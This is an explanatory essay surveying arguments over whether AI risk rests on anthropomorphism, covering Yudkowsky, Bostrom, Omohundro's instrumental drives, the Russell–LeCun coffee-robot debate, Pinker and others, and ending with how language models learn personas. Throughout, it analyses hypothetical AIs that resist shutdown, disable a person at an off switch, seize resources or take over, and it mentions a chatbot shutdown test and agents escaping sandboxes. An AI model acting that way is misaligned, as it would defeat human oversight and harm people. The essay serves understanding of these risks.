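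The list may not fully explain the high score for Mog, Beebo and Swek, either. Students heard a detailed description of Uncomp too, but their adjusted accuracy was only 59.9%. They listened to recordings and relied on memory, with two seconds for each answer. God's score was about 17 points higher in print than on tape. If print had helped as much with Uncomp, its score would have been about 77%, still well below the 92.5% for Mog, Beebo and Swek. The comparison is rough because the scores come from two experiments with different students. The rest of the gap could come from having the description at hand, or from Uncomp being more complicated.

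The practical lesson for forecasters is to write down what they know about a particular system and check each prediction against it, because remembering that the system isn't human is not enough. The theology graduates' results suggest that experts need to do this too.

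## From malice to indifference: the claim that an AI neither loves nor hates

Barrett and Keil's experiments don't show which human motives people are most likely to see in an AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky mostly argued with people who expected bad motives, such as resentment and a wish to rebel. By 2006 he was more worried about people who expected good motives, and he put much more stress on the danger of misplaced trust. His basic view had hardly changed, since it already implied that an AI wouldn't love or hate anyone unless something made it do so.

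The 2001 text already contained the idea of a harmful but indifferent machine, mostly in passing. In a footnote, Yudkowsky describes the traffic controller that runs over pedestrians as an "ordinary, everyday traffic controller" rather than a fanatic. He also guarantees that an AI trying to exterminate humanity would not make speeches about humans having had their time, like the dinosaurs. He says only AIs in Hollywood films do that.

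In the 2006 draft of the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky accuses optimists and pessimists of the same error, which he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. Someone reasons that a superintelligence could build cheesecakes the size of cities, so the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, without asking whether the AI would want to build them. Pessimists make this error when they go from "AI could wipe out humanity" to "we should not build AI", as do optimists who go from "AI could invent treatments that save millions of lives" to "we should build AI".

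This is a little unfair to the pessimists. A person can reasonably refuse to build something that could kill everyone without being sure that it would want to. The optimist's case, by contrast, depends on the AI using its abilities for medicine.

Yudkowsky then urges readers not to think up reasons why an AI would be friendly regardless of its design. He compares AI to natural selection, which "isn't friendly, nor does it hate you, nor will it leave you alone". For example, natural selection produced wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive, but not out of cruelty.

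### A willing servant or a maker of paperclips

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) calls anthropomorphizing superintelligence "a most fecund source of misconceptions". He writes that humans are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its supergoal and feel no desire to revolt. It could also have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, in which case it would resist any attempt to change that goal and might turn first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

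Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would stay friendly, because it would judge any change to itself by the goal it already had. Yudkowsky later illustrated the same reasoning with the murder pill. Bostrom compares such an AI to a true friend, who wouldn't try to become someone who wants to hurt you. He admits that this needn't apply to humans, whose competing drives may not include a top goal, and takes that as a reason to build AIs that have one.

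But by the same argument, an AI would also keep a bad goal, such as making paperclips, so a great deal depends on the goal its designers choose at the start. Bostrom worries that a well-meaning team could make a big mistake or create a false utopia that lacks something essential to human flourishing. He still concludes that the overall risk seems lowest if people build superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible, because it could protect them from other dangers such as nanotechnology weapons.

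### Hibbard's plan for machines that love people

In a 2001 article, "Super-Intelligent Machines", Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed giving machines emotions instead of laws, with unconditional love for all humans as the main one. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this learned recognition into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Human happiness would reinforce a machine's behaviour, and unhappiness would discourage it. The machines would also learn to predict human happiness, much as investors use learning machines to predict prices.

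Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that an AI could satisfy these values with a euphoric drug given to everyone, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". He argued that the plan would seem to work until the AI could replace people and expected to win the fight. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, replied that the essence of intelligence is a simulation model of the world that predicts long-term effects.

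In the draft chapter, the mannequins became tiny molecular smiley faces, which the AI would spread across the galaxy. Yudkowsky supports the objection with a story about the US Army, though he warns that it may be apocryphal. Researchers had 100 photos of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set, and it classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

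A machine trained on smiling people could go wrong in the same way. It might learn to value either happy people or smile-shaped patterns. If every smile in the training data belongs to a happy person, both rules fit the data perfectly, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. The two rules lead to different behavior once the machine can make smiles without people.

Hibbard (2006) replied the day after Yudkowsky circulated the draft. He said that he had never recommended the kind of network in the Army story, that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build recognition that tiny smiley faces wouldn't fool, and that he had moved on from the 2001 idea. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) added that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm. Reinforcement learning is a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its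 means of achieving them, and Yudkowsky makes the same separation. A later critic's essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, quotes a sharper version of Hibbard's complaint, that the AI would have to be clever enough to take over the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

Yudkowsky replied that he had singled Hibbard out because Hibbard had published his proposal, and that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes. He also wrote that the AI "*is* the code", so there is no separate, sensible AI to check whether the code matches what the programmers meant. An AI could know that molecular smiley faces aren't people and that its makers had wanted happy people. If its values count the smiley faces anyway, this knowledge gives it no reason to stop making them.

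This answers the charge that the AI would have to be stupid, but it doesn't fully answer Hibbard, who was talking about the recogniser that defines the AI's values. If that recogniser rejects smiley faces, the AI won't fill the galaxy with them. Yudkowsky would have to show that something else people don't want would still score highly with it. The drug is a better example here because drugged people are real people who are really smiling. Someone has to decide whether their happiness counts, because photographs of ordinary happy people don't settle it.

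Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky relied on particular examples, such as primitive neural networks, and hadn't shown a general problem. By then he preferred a two-layer design from 2004. People's expressions of agreement would train the machine to recognise happiness, and the happiness it recognised would reinforce its actions. Yudkowsky predicted that such a machine would produce tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard was right that a counterexample to each design doesn't prove that every design fails. But both of his designs rewarded a sign of what people want, and a powerful machine may be able to produce the sign more easily than the thing itself.

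Hibbard's mistake, if he made one, is hard to call anthropomorphism. His proposal was about how to make machines love people, so he didn't assume they would do so naturally. Yudkowsky classifies the case as "technical failure", in which the code doesn't do what its programmers think it does. He contrasts this with "philosophical failure", in which they set out to build the wrong thing. An AI that correctly pursues happiness and drugs everyone would be closer to that. Yudkowsky's later post *Magical Categories* points out that Hibbard's proposal appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, so it was not a straw man. The proposal shows how hard it is to specify a goal, which is a different problem from the bias that opens the chapter.

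### Made of atoms

The draft's most famous sentence is in its ninth section, "Threats and promises", long after the discussion of anthropomorphism. Yudkowsky writes that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", and adds that it could put the atoms in your body to some other use. The journalist Tom Chivers took the title of his book *The AI Does Not Hate You* from this line, as Aaronson notes in *Book Review*.

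By this point Yudkowsky has made some large assumptions about the AI. It thinks a million times as fast as a human, so it gets through a year of thought in 31 seconds. In about a week, or some 19,000 years of thinking time, it acquires molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom. It can then rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goals, without needing robot armies or blackmail. Yudkowsky writes that this is fatal unless the AI specifically takes into account what the change does to living things and people. So he means "atoms" literally, because a machine that can turn any matter into anything else can use a human body as raw material, just as it can use a rock.

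One can set out the argument behind the line as four premises:

1. The AI has goals and acts to achieve them.
2. Nothing in its goals protects people.
3. It has enough power to carry out its plans even if people resist.
4. People, or the resources they depend on, are useful to it.

If all four premises are true, people are in great danger. But rejecting anthropomorphism supports only a small part of this argument. It is only a reason not to assume that an AI will love or hate people just because humans do. An AI may still love people because somebody designed it to, so even the second premise needs further support. The other three have nothing to do with anthropomorphism, and they are needed because indifference alone doesn't make a machine dangerous. A pocket calculator is safe even though it neither loves nor hates its owner.

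Yudkowsky later put a similar list of statements to the economist Bryan Caplan and asked which he denied. Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". Someone can accept Yudkowsky's whole case against anthropomorphic optimism and still reject his conclusion by denying another premise.

The fourth premise is weaker than it looks if it is only about human bodies. Eight billion people weigh roughly 400 billion kilograms, less than a ten-trillionth of the mass of the earth, so an AI that needed atoms would do better to take them from rock. The premise makes more sense if it covers what people need to live. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post about whether an indifferent AI would leave us alone, points to the large amount of energy in the biosphere. An AI that collected most of the sunlight before it reached the ground would kill nearly everyone, even if it had no use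 for the atoms in their bodies.

Let *g* be what the AI gains by taking the resources that people live on, *c* what it costs to take them, and *v* the value it places on people's survival. It takes the resources if

*g* > *c* + *v*.

If *v* is zero and the AI is so powerful that *c* is close to zero, almost any gain is enough. Yudkowsky says in the 2001 text that the benefit of converting the whole solar system might be extremely minor, but that an AI whose goals give no weight to what is already there would still do it. With a gain that small, however, even a fairly small *v* would save us. The argument therefore depends on the AI being almost completely indifferent, or on people having something of great value to it.

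### The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe

The 2001 text gives a worked example, which Wikipedia's *Instrumental convergence* traces to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a then-unproved conjecture connected with prime numbers. The AI decides it needs more computing power, so it turns all the matter in the solar system into computer hardware and exterminates humanity in the process.

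If the AI is Friendly and wants to solve the problem only because somebody asked it to, exterminating humanity would defeat its purpose, since among other things it would kill the person who wanted the answer. Yudkowsky compares this mistake to putting on your shoes before your socks. The AI could still make it if it failed to think far enough ahead. He suggests a simple check, in which the AI estimates how many grams of matter an action will affect and thinks much harder about the consequences when the number is large. He also expects an AI capable of rebuilding the solar system to be clever enough to notice that destroying it isn't Friendly.

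Suppose the programmers made solving the Riemann Hypothesis the AI's only supergoal. They wanted a proof so that they could read it, and they wouldn't have killed six billion people to get it, but they left all this out of the goal. Greater intelligence won't help, because the AI may understand exactly what they left out and still have no goal that gives it a reason to care.

The two AIs can be equally intelligent, and neither hates anyone. They differ only in whether their goals protect people. The catastrophe also depends on whether the AI is able to dismantle the solar system and whether doing so would help it find the proof. An AI confined to one desktop computer couldn't dismantle the solar system, and one that could find the proof in a minute would have little reason to.

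In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that making the Riemann Hypothesis an AI's supergoal would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". But he noticed that people who wanted to control AIs often proposed something similar but subtler, which was to make the AI's ultimate goal something they themselves wanted as a means. In the 2008 chapter he describes a programmer who builds an AI to bring about communism, or some other favourite political system, because the system is supposed to make people happy. The AI would keep pursuing that system even after learning that it made people miserable.

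### Self-protection without a self

Converting the solar system is an extreme example of an instrumental goal, a subgoal useful for many different supergoals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the best-known account of such goals in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). By "drives" he meant tendencies that a goal-seeking system will have unless its designers counteract them. His example is a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, will resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival or a love of property.

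Suppose the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible. It expects to win another 1,000 if it stays on and none if someone switches it off. A 10% chance of preventing the shutdown is then worth 100 wins on average. The robot will try to prevent it unless trying would lose it more than 100 wins in some other way, or its goals include something besides winning. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, which would help it play better. It could do both without fearing death or enjoying wealth.

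This reasoning doesn't cover every goal. In 2001 Yudkowsky noted that an AI whose goal can be achieved once and for all gains nothing by surviving afterwards, and that one whose goal is to end its own existence has no use for survival. Subgoals such as survival appear when a goal needs constant attention or when the AI can always achieve a little more of it. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) examined Omohundro's paper along with four other well-known predictions. They concluded that Omohundro's paper works much better as a warning about what could happen than as a statement of what must happen, though they found it useful as a simplified model of AI.

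Omohundro's argument is compatible with Yudkowsky's 2001 claim that selfishness is an evolved trait. Yudkowsky was denying that an AI would have its own welfare as a supergoal, valued for its own sake, unless evolution or a programmer gave it observer-centred goals. The chess robot is consistent with this, because it protects itself only in order to win games. An unselfish AI may still defend itself or take what it needs. Yudkowsky didn't deny this, though his readers could easily have missed it, because the section on selfishness comes some fifty pages before the one on instrumental goals.

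An unselfish AI would behave differently from a selfish one in some situations. Yudkowsky writes that an unselfish AI wants the future to contain an effective entity with its goals, and doesn't mind whether that entity is itself or one that has just arrived from the star Aldebaran. So the chess robot would let someone take it apart to build a better robot with the same goal, whereas a selfish robot would refuse. But both would probably resist a programmer who tried to make them play draughts instead, so leaving out selfishness doesn't solve the programmer's problem.

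### Designers choose the goals

The second premise, that nothing in the AI's goals protects people, is the most open to attack. Most possible minds may be indifferent to people, but engineers try to give an AI goals that suit them rather than picking a design at random. They don't want to be turned into computer hardware, so they would try to give it goals that protect people.

Both Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept much of this. Bostrom says it is up to the designers to specify a superintelligence's original motivations. Yudkowsky likewise wants designers to choose a particular AI whose good effects they can justifiably predict. So both need another reason to expect the designers to fail.

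Their reason is that human values are very hard to state exactly. If the programmers in the Riemann example add a rule against killing people, the AI might keep everyone alive but unconscious in storage while it uses the rest of the planet. If they require people to be awake and happy, it could use Hibbard's smiles or the euphoric drug. The programmers can forbid those too, but they have to think of each problem before the AI finds it.

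To see roughly why this could be serious, suppose that a good future depends on 100 separate things, and that the programmers have an independent 99% chance of getting each one right. Their chance of getting them all right is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. How much this matters depends on how disastrous a single omission would be and whether people can correct their mistakes. An AI that failed to value music would give us a worse future, but not an empty one. If Bostrom is right that a superintelligence would protect its top goal, however, people may get only one attempt. This is presumably one reason Yudkowsky in 2001 listed "preserving the current supergoal content" among the instrumental goals that designers should avoid. He wanted an AI that would treat its goals as a possibly mistaken version of what its programmers had intended.

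Designers may also not need to write human values down. Bostrom suggests asking a superintelligence to estimate how we would judge an outcome if we had thought about it for a very long time. In the 2001 text, Yudkowsky observes that the Riemann story alarms people only because everyone, including the sceptic who tells it, already knows that the ending is unfriendly. He thought that if an AI could fully understand how people make such judgments, its designers might not need to compromise. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a much later critique, argues that the way humans form values isn't that complex and relies on principles similar to those behind current deep learning.

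If so, an AI might learn human values from examples without anyone stating them exactly. The designers would still have to make sure it acted on what it had learned, because an AI can know what people want and still pursue something else.

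## The charge turned back on those who warn about AI

Yudkowsky and Bostrom argue that an AI could be deadly without any humanlike malice. Since about 2007, critics have accused them and others who share their worries of anthropomorphism. Some say the fear of AI is itself a projection of human ambition. Others defend expecting AI to be humanlike, arguing either that people are likely to build it that way or that only a machine with a human nature could be good.

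### Ambition as a primate trait

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known accusation of projection when he wrote in 2015 that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Shermer (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*, quotes this along with Pinker's suggestion that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone.

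In 2019 Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, set out the reasoning in full:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal. It doesn't supply the goal.
2. In humans, intelligence comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources, because natural selection is competitive.
3. An AI that people design has no such history, so being intelligent gives it no reason to want power.
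4. Those who expect it to want power have mistaken a circuit in the primate brain for the nature of intelligence.

Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) separates intelligence from goals in the same way, under the name "orthogonality thesis", and Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that an AI won't have a human drive unless something puts it there. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) lists, among the common objections to worrying about AI, the claim that drives for self-preservation and control "don't just appear". This objection takes Yudkowsky's reason for thinking Friendly AI possible and uses it to argue that Friendly AI is unnecessary.

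Bostrom then makes Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals. Pinker's four steps don't rebut it, because an AI could gather resources without wanting to dominate anyone.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, made much the same case as Pinker in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They wrote that we confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status. AI systems never went through natural selection or needed a survival instinct. If we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we might associate intelligence with cooperation instead. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates, so dominance seems more closely linked to testosterone than to intelligence.

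This is reasonable evidence that intelligence doesn't produce a love of power. It is less relevant to harm done without it, since a peaceful herd of elephants can still strip the trees that other animals live on. The premise about natural selection is also open to doubt. *The selfish machine* quotes it before turning to Hendrycks's argument that competition already subjects AI systems to selection.

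### The coffee robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, objected to it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A woman nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches her off. If the coffee is worth 1 and the woman stops the robot with probability *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves her alone and 1 if it presses the button. So it presses the button however small *p* is, without any hatred, survival instinct or desire for power.

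Zador replied that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate. If pressing the button carries a chance *q* that someone stops the robot in return, the robot presses it only if *q* is smaller than *p*, which would seldom be true outside a toy example. LeCun answered that nobody would leave out the safeguards, any more than they would build a car without brakes. If the designer adds a penalty *k* for harming a person, the robot presses the button only if *p* is greater than *k*, so a penalty larger than the value of one cup of coffee solves the problem.

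Both replies work for this robot, and neither depends on how AI differs from evolved animals. But Zador also mentioned that an all-powerful robot could protect itself with an impenetrable force field around its off switch. A penalty for harming people wouldn't prevent that, and Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. The designer could add a second penalty, but would then have to anticipate what the robot might try next.

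LeCun wanted designers to be able to change a machine's objectives quickly, since he didn't expect them to get everything right the first time. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both of them, because people did make the mistake but were able to correct it, as the system had no means of stopping them.

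Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, concluded that the real disagreement was over whether people can handle "value misalignment", a mismatch between a machine's goals and ours. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, whereas Russell wasn't. People could therefore agree on the odds and still disagree about how much to worry. If failure meant human extinction, a 0.1% chance of it would amount to an expected eight million deaths in a world of eight billion people.

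The following year, Pinker took up the self-preservation argument in a debate with Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He called it fallacious because his iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it into a toilet, and a bee will sting an intruder even though stinging kills it. The phone is a poor counterexample, since it doesn't plan. The bee behaves much as Omohundro's argument would predict, because on Pinker's own account its behaviour serves the colony's survival, and dying is sometimes the best way to achieve that. Pinker still wrote of "an alpha-male lust for domination" in the later *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, where readers complained that he was ignoring instrumental goals. He doesn't seem to have published a new version of the argument in 2025 or 2026.

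Other critics think the argument from instrumental goals is itself anthropomorphic. According to Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, the argument relies too much on an analogy with evolved organisms. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry blames the word "goal", which covers both the fixed drives of animals and the narrow, context-dependent targets of computer programs. But Russell's robot has a goal of the narrow kind, and it presses the button anyway. A narrow goal still limits the danger because, as LeCun noted, the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.

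Careless wording makes the charge of anthropomorphism easier to bring. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said of a test in which a chatbot faced being shut down, "They want to survive like we do." When Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) asked him whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he answered with the argument from subgoals. His first remark compares the machine to us, but his defence of it doesn't depend on that comparison.

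### LeCun's view in 2026

LeCun still dismisses the danger, but he now argues more from engineering than from evolution. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that in 2025 he expected future AI to pursue objectives within built-in guardrails that would make it safe by construction. In October 2026 he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the year's incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Leaks explain how the agents got out, but not why they did harm once outside.

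Later that month Yann LeCun told an audience in Seoul that today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity and that building AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets, according to Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

LeCun can't argue that AI will lack goals, because he is trying to build AI that has them. In the interview *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss machines with a "world model" that predicts the results of their actions. Someone specifies an outcome, and the machine searches for a series of actions that will achieve it. LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match humans in every domain. Such a machine is well equipped to predict that it can't achieve the outcome if someone switches it off, so his confidence in its safety depends on the guardrails.

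### A devil in their own image

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks that AI doom stories reflect corporate greed. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), he starts with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to turn the earth into strawberry fields. Chiang argues that superintelligence is so poorly defined that we could just as easily imagine a kindly genie or a mathematician absorbed in theorems nobody else understands. Technologists instead imagine something that grows exponentially, destroys its competitors and accepts no outside control, which he says is what every tech start-up wants to do. Chiang believes they are sincere, but says they have unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

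In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander replies that a resemblance proves very little. Fusion power plants would resemble stars, for good physical reasons, but nobody concludes from this that such plants will never exist.

The dates don't fit Chiang's explanation very well either. Yudkowsky published the story of the Riemann Hypothesis in 2001 and Bostrom wrote about paperclips in 2003, before Facebook or Uber existed. These dates weaken the explanation but don't refute it, because Silicon Valley already had ambitious companies by then. Even if Chiang is right about why Musk believes in the danger, Musk's belief could still be true.

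The comparison with companies can also support the warning about AI. Russell, borrowing an idea from the inventor Danny Hillis, told Pinker that the fossil fuel industry behaves like a machine that maximises profit regardless of the damage, and that it has outwitted the rest of humanity. Pinker thought a simpler explanation was that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. On either account, a large system did harm that few of the people in it wanted.

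Chiang's main objection is that the strawberry AI lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what it is doing is a good idea. He writes that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberry fields is in nobody's interest. But the AI could realise this and carry on, as Yudkowsky's maker of smiley faces would. Chiang, who accuses technologists of attributing their own vices to the machine, seems here to assume it would have an ordinary person's conscience.

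### Hyperanthropomorphism

The essayist Venkatesh Rao objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, accuses people who fear AI of taking vague traits they see in themselves, such as intelligence and intention, and imagining "super" versions of them in a machine. He thinks they reason roughly as follows:

1. They pick something measurable, such as how many moves ahead a program can look.
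2. They treat an increase in this number as an increase in intelligence.
3. They assume that other traits, such as sentience, are increasing along with it.
4. They combine all these traits into a single imagined being and ask what it will do to us.

Rao points out that a printed bus timetable arguably "thinks" a thousand moves ahead. He is right that progress on one measure doesn't show that a system is becoming more capable in general.

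Rao also says that the fear makes sense only if there is "something it is like" to be the machine, a phrase the philosopher Thomas Nagel used about bats. Rao thinks this requires coherent experience of a world, which a robot with a body might have but a program trained on text and pictures from the internet could not. He accepts that aligning a robot's goals with ours might be a real problem if someone gave it this kind of experience and greatly increased its abilities, but he thinks that is about as likely as discovering that ghosts are real.

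Rao doesn't explain why a machine would need experience to be dangerous. The coffee robot's best plan is the same whether or not it feels anything, and Deep Blue beat Kasparov before anyone had settled what, if anything, it experienced. One reader asked Rao a more useful question. If a robot with a body could learn to plan, invent technology and recover from setbacks, did he think that nobody would ever build one, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to? Any of these would be a real reason not to worry, whether or not the people who do worry are anthropomorphising.

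### Expecting what people will build

Around 2010, some of Yudkowsky's own readers were discussing why people find it easier to imagine an AI that resents us than one whose goals don't include us. One of them argued that an AI that thinks like a human was far more likely. To become very intelligent, an AI would have to understand human language, and thinking in language requires abilities so humanlike that they rule out most other designs. A loose imitation of a human brain would be enough, so engineers wouldn't need to copy a particular one. Such an AI would also be easier to build and more useful to us, so expecting humanlike AI would help bring it about.

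Another reader asked why expecting an AI to have a primate's drive for status would lead anyone to build one with that drive. The first reader replied that a humanlike way of thinking needn't include humanlike emotions or a drive for status, and mentioned alexithymia, a condition in which people have trouble identifying and describing their own feelings. Alexithymia is weak evidence for this, because people who can't describe an emotion may still have it and act on it. The first reader also conceded most of Yudkowsky's point. A machine can understand resentment well enough to discuss it without resenting anyone, and Yudkowsky was arguing mainly against expecting AI to have human motives.

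The reader was still right that designers' needs matter more than the number of possible minds. Yampolskiy's list of sceptical objections includes a shorter version, that nobody pulls an AI at random from mind design space. But some human traits would be more useful than others. A customer might pay for a machine that understands sarcasm or notices when someone is upset, but probably not for one that envies its owner. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect humanlike understanding, some reason to expect humanlike manners, and much less reason to expect human ambition, unless designers can't prevent ambition from coming with the other traits.

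### A nature like ours

In *Robot Ethics: Why "Friendly AI" Won't Work*, Blake, Stahl and Fairweather agree with Yudkowsky that an AI without our evolutionary history wouldn't share our values, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that many of a truly alien AI's values will conflict with any sympathy for humanity that engineers insert, and that an AI able to rewrite itself will drop that sympathy first. They would rather build a machine with a nature like ours, a social being that we treat as an equal. Such a machine, they argue, should have no more trouble being good than we do.

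The objection depends on the AI having values before anyone adds Friendliness. In the design Yudkowsky described in 2001, Friendliness is the top goal and there is no deeper nature for it to conflict with, so the AI would have no reason to remove it. The objection is stronger against a method that first produces a mind with unknown goals and then tries to correct them.

Pinker's argument also applies to the proposal by Blake and colleagues. If human brains combine intelligence with a desire to dominate, a machine with a human nature would acquire the drive that he says AI will lack. Blake and colleagues admit that they can't guarantee a good result, but "no more trouble being good than we do" is a worrying standard for something very powerful. Suppose that one person in twenty would abuse absolute power. Then a single all-powerful machine with an ordinary human character has a 5% chance of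 doing so. With ten such machines, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%, although the others might be able to restrain it.

An incomplete copy of human psychology could be worse, since it might include human selfishness without the instincts that limit it. People's circumstances also limit their selfishness. They get old, need one another's help and can seldom overpower everyone they meet, but a machine with a perfect copy of human psychology might face none of these limits. Treating it as an equal would also be difficult if it were far more powerful than we are.

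### Where Pinker and Russell still disagree

By the time of their 2020 debate, neither Pinker nor Russell expected a machine to lust after power. Russell said he knew of no serious thinker who did, and he didn't consider human extinction by AI particularly plausible. Pinker agreed that a "super-optimizer" with a single goal would be a menace. They still disagreed about whether anyone would build one and whether its designers could give it the right goals.

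On the first question, Pinker and Russell disagreed about what companies will fund and sell. Pinker said AI companies were not spending money on super-optimizers with the power to kidnap people for cancer experiments. He preferred tools that solve specific problems to general systems that pursue a goal by any means. Russell thought the field was already heading the wrong way, because its standard method was to give a machine a fixed objective to optimize. Someone could settle this disagreement by looking at what companies build, without asking whether Russell is projecting his own ambition or Pinker his own good sense.

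Pinker argued that disaster stories about an AI's goals are self-refuting. They require designers who are brilliant enough to build the machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also require a machine that is both brilliant and stupid, as Hibbard had complained earlier. Pinker also wrote that weighing conflicting goals and interpreting a speaker's intentions are part of intelligence itself. One could accuse him of anthropomorphism, since a person who understands a request usually also cares about the person making it. That accusation would settle no more than his own does, because whether a machine acts on what it understands depends on how people build it.

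Pinker thought designers would include several goals, as car makers include brakes and a muffler. Russell answered that several goals still amount to one ranking of possible futures, and that the ranking will leave something out. Nobody would think to list the colour of the sky, for example, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimiser tends to set anything its objective omits to an extreme value. If an AI has to divide 100 square kilometres between farms and forest, and its objective counts farms but not forest, it will farm all 100 as long as more farmland helps even slightly.

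Pinker's other safeguard was to test the system before giving it control of anything. Russell replied that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the multiplication circuit. Testing a very powerful AI would also require simulating the world it acts in.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain what people want and treat human behaviour as evidence about it. Suppose a robot assigns a plan a 90% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 10% chance of being worth −50. If it goes ahead, the plan is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. If it lets her decide, and she switches it off only when the plan is bad, the average rises to 0.9 × 10 = 9. So the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. A robot that was certain the plan was good would gain nothing by letting her decide.

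This works only if the owner can recognise a bad plan and the robot considers the right possibilities. Alexander's review of *Human Compatible* gives the example of someone who values paperclips at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A robot that never considers that the value might depend on the day can't learn this, however much evidence it sees. But a robot that considers every conceivable pattern can't learn anything general, because the evidence might apply only to that person at that minute. According to the review, Russell admitted there was "no working example" of an AI that could solve this kind of problem.

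## Machines trained on human writing and the limits of the diagnosis

In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that human drives are too complex to appear in software unless someone builds them in or recreates the evolution that produced them. Today's chatbots instead acquire humanlike behaviour from training on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by or about people who are angry, jealous, ambitious or in love. The reader who predicted around 2010 that AI would become humanlike through language was right about how this would happen, although it is still unclear how deep the resemblance goes.

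### From predicting text to playing an assistant

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for each word, or part of a word, that could come next. The first stage of its training, pre-training, repeats a simple cycle:

1. A program shows the network part of a document, such as a novel or an argument on a web forum.
2. The network assigns probabilities to the possible next words.
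3. The program looks up the word that the author actually wrote and charges a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that word. A probability of 50% costs 0.69, and a probability of 1% costs 4.6.
4. Backpropagation adjusts the network's connections slightly, so that the author's word would have been more probable.

Nothing in this cycle mentions motives, but it is hard to predict what people will write without some idea of what they want. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, give an example in *The Persona Selection Model*. They gave a model that had only been through pre-training the start of a story in which Linda hopes that her former colleague David will recommend her for a job. In the model's continuation, David had been quietly pursuing the same job and gave Linda a lukewarm reference. To write this, the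 network needs something that functions like an understanding of rivalry. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model can simulate in this way "personas".

In the second stage, developers turn the network into a chatbot. They lay out the text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the network supplies the Assistant's lines. This already produces a crude chatbot, because the most likely next line in a dialogue with a helpful assistant is a helpful one. Further training then makes helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. According to the persona selection model, the second stage mostly selects and refines one of the many characters that the network learned to simulate in the first stage.

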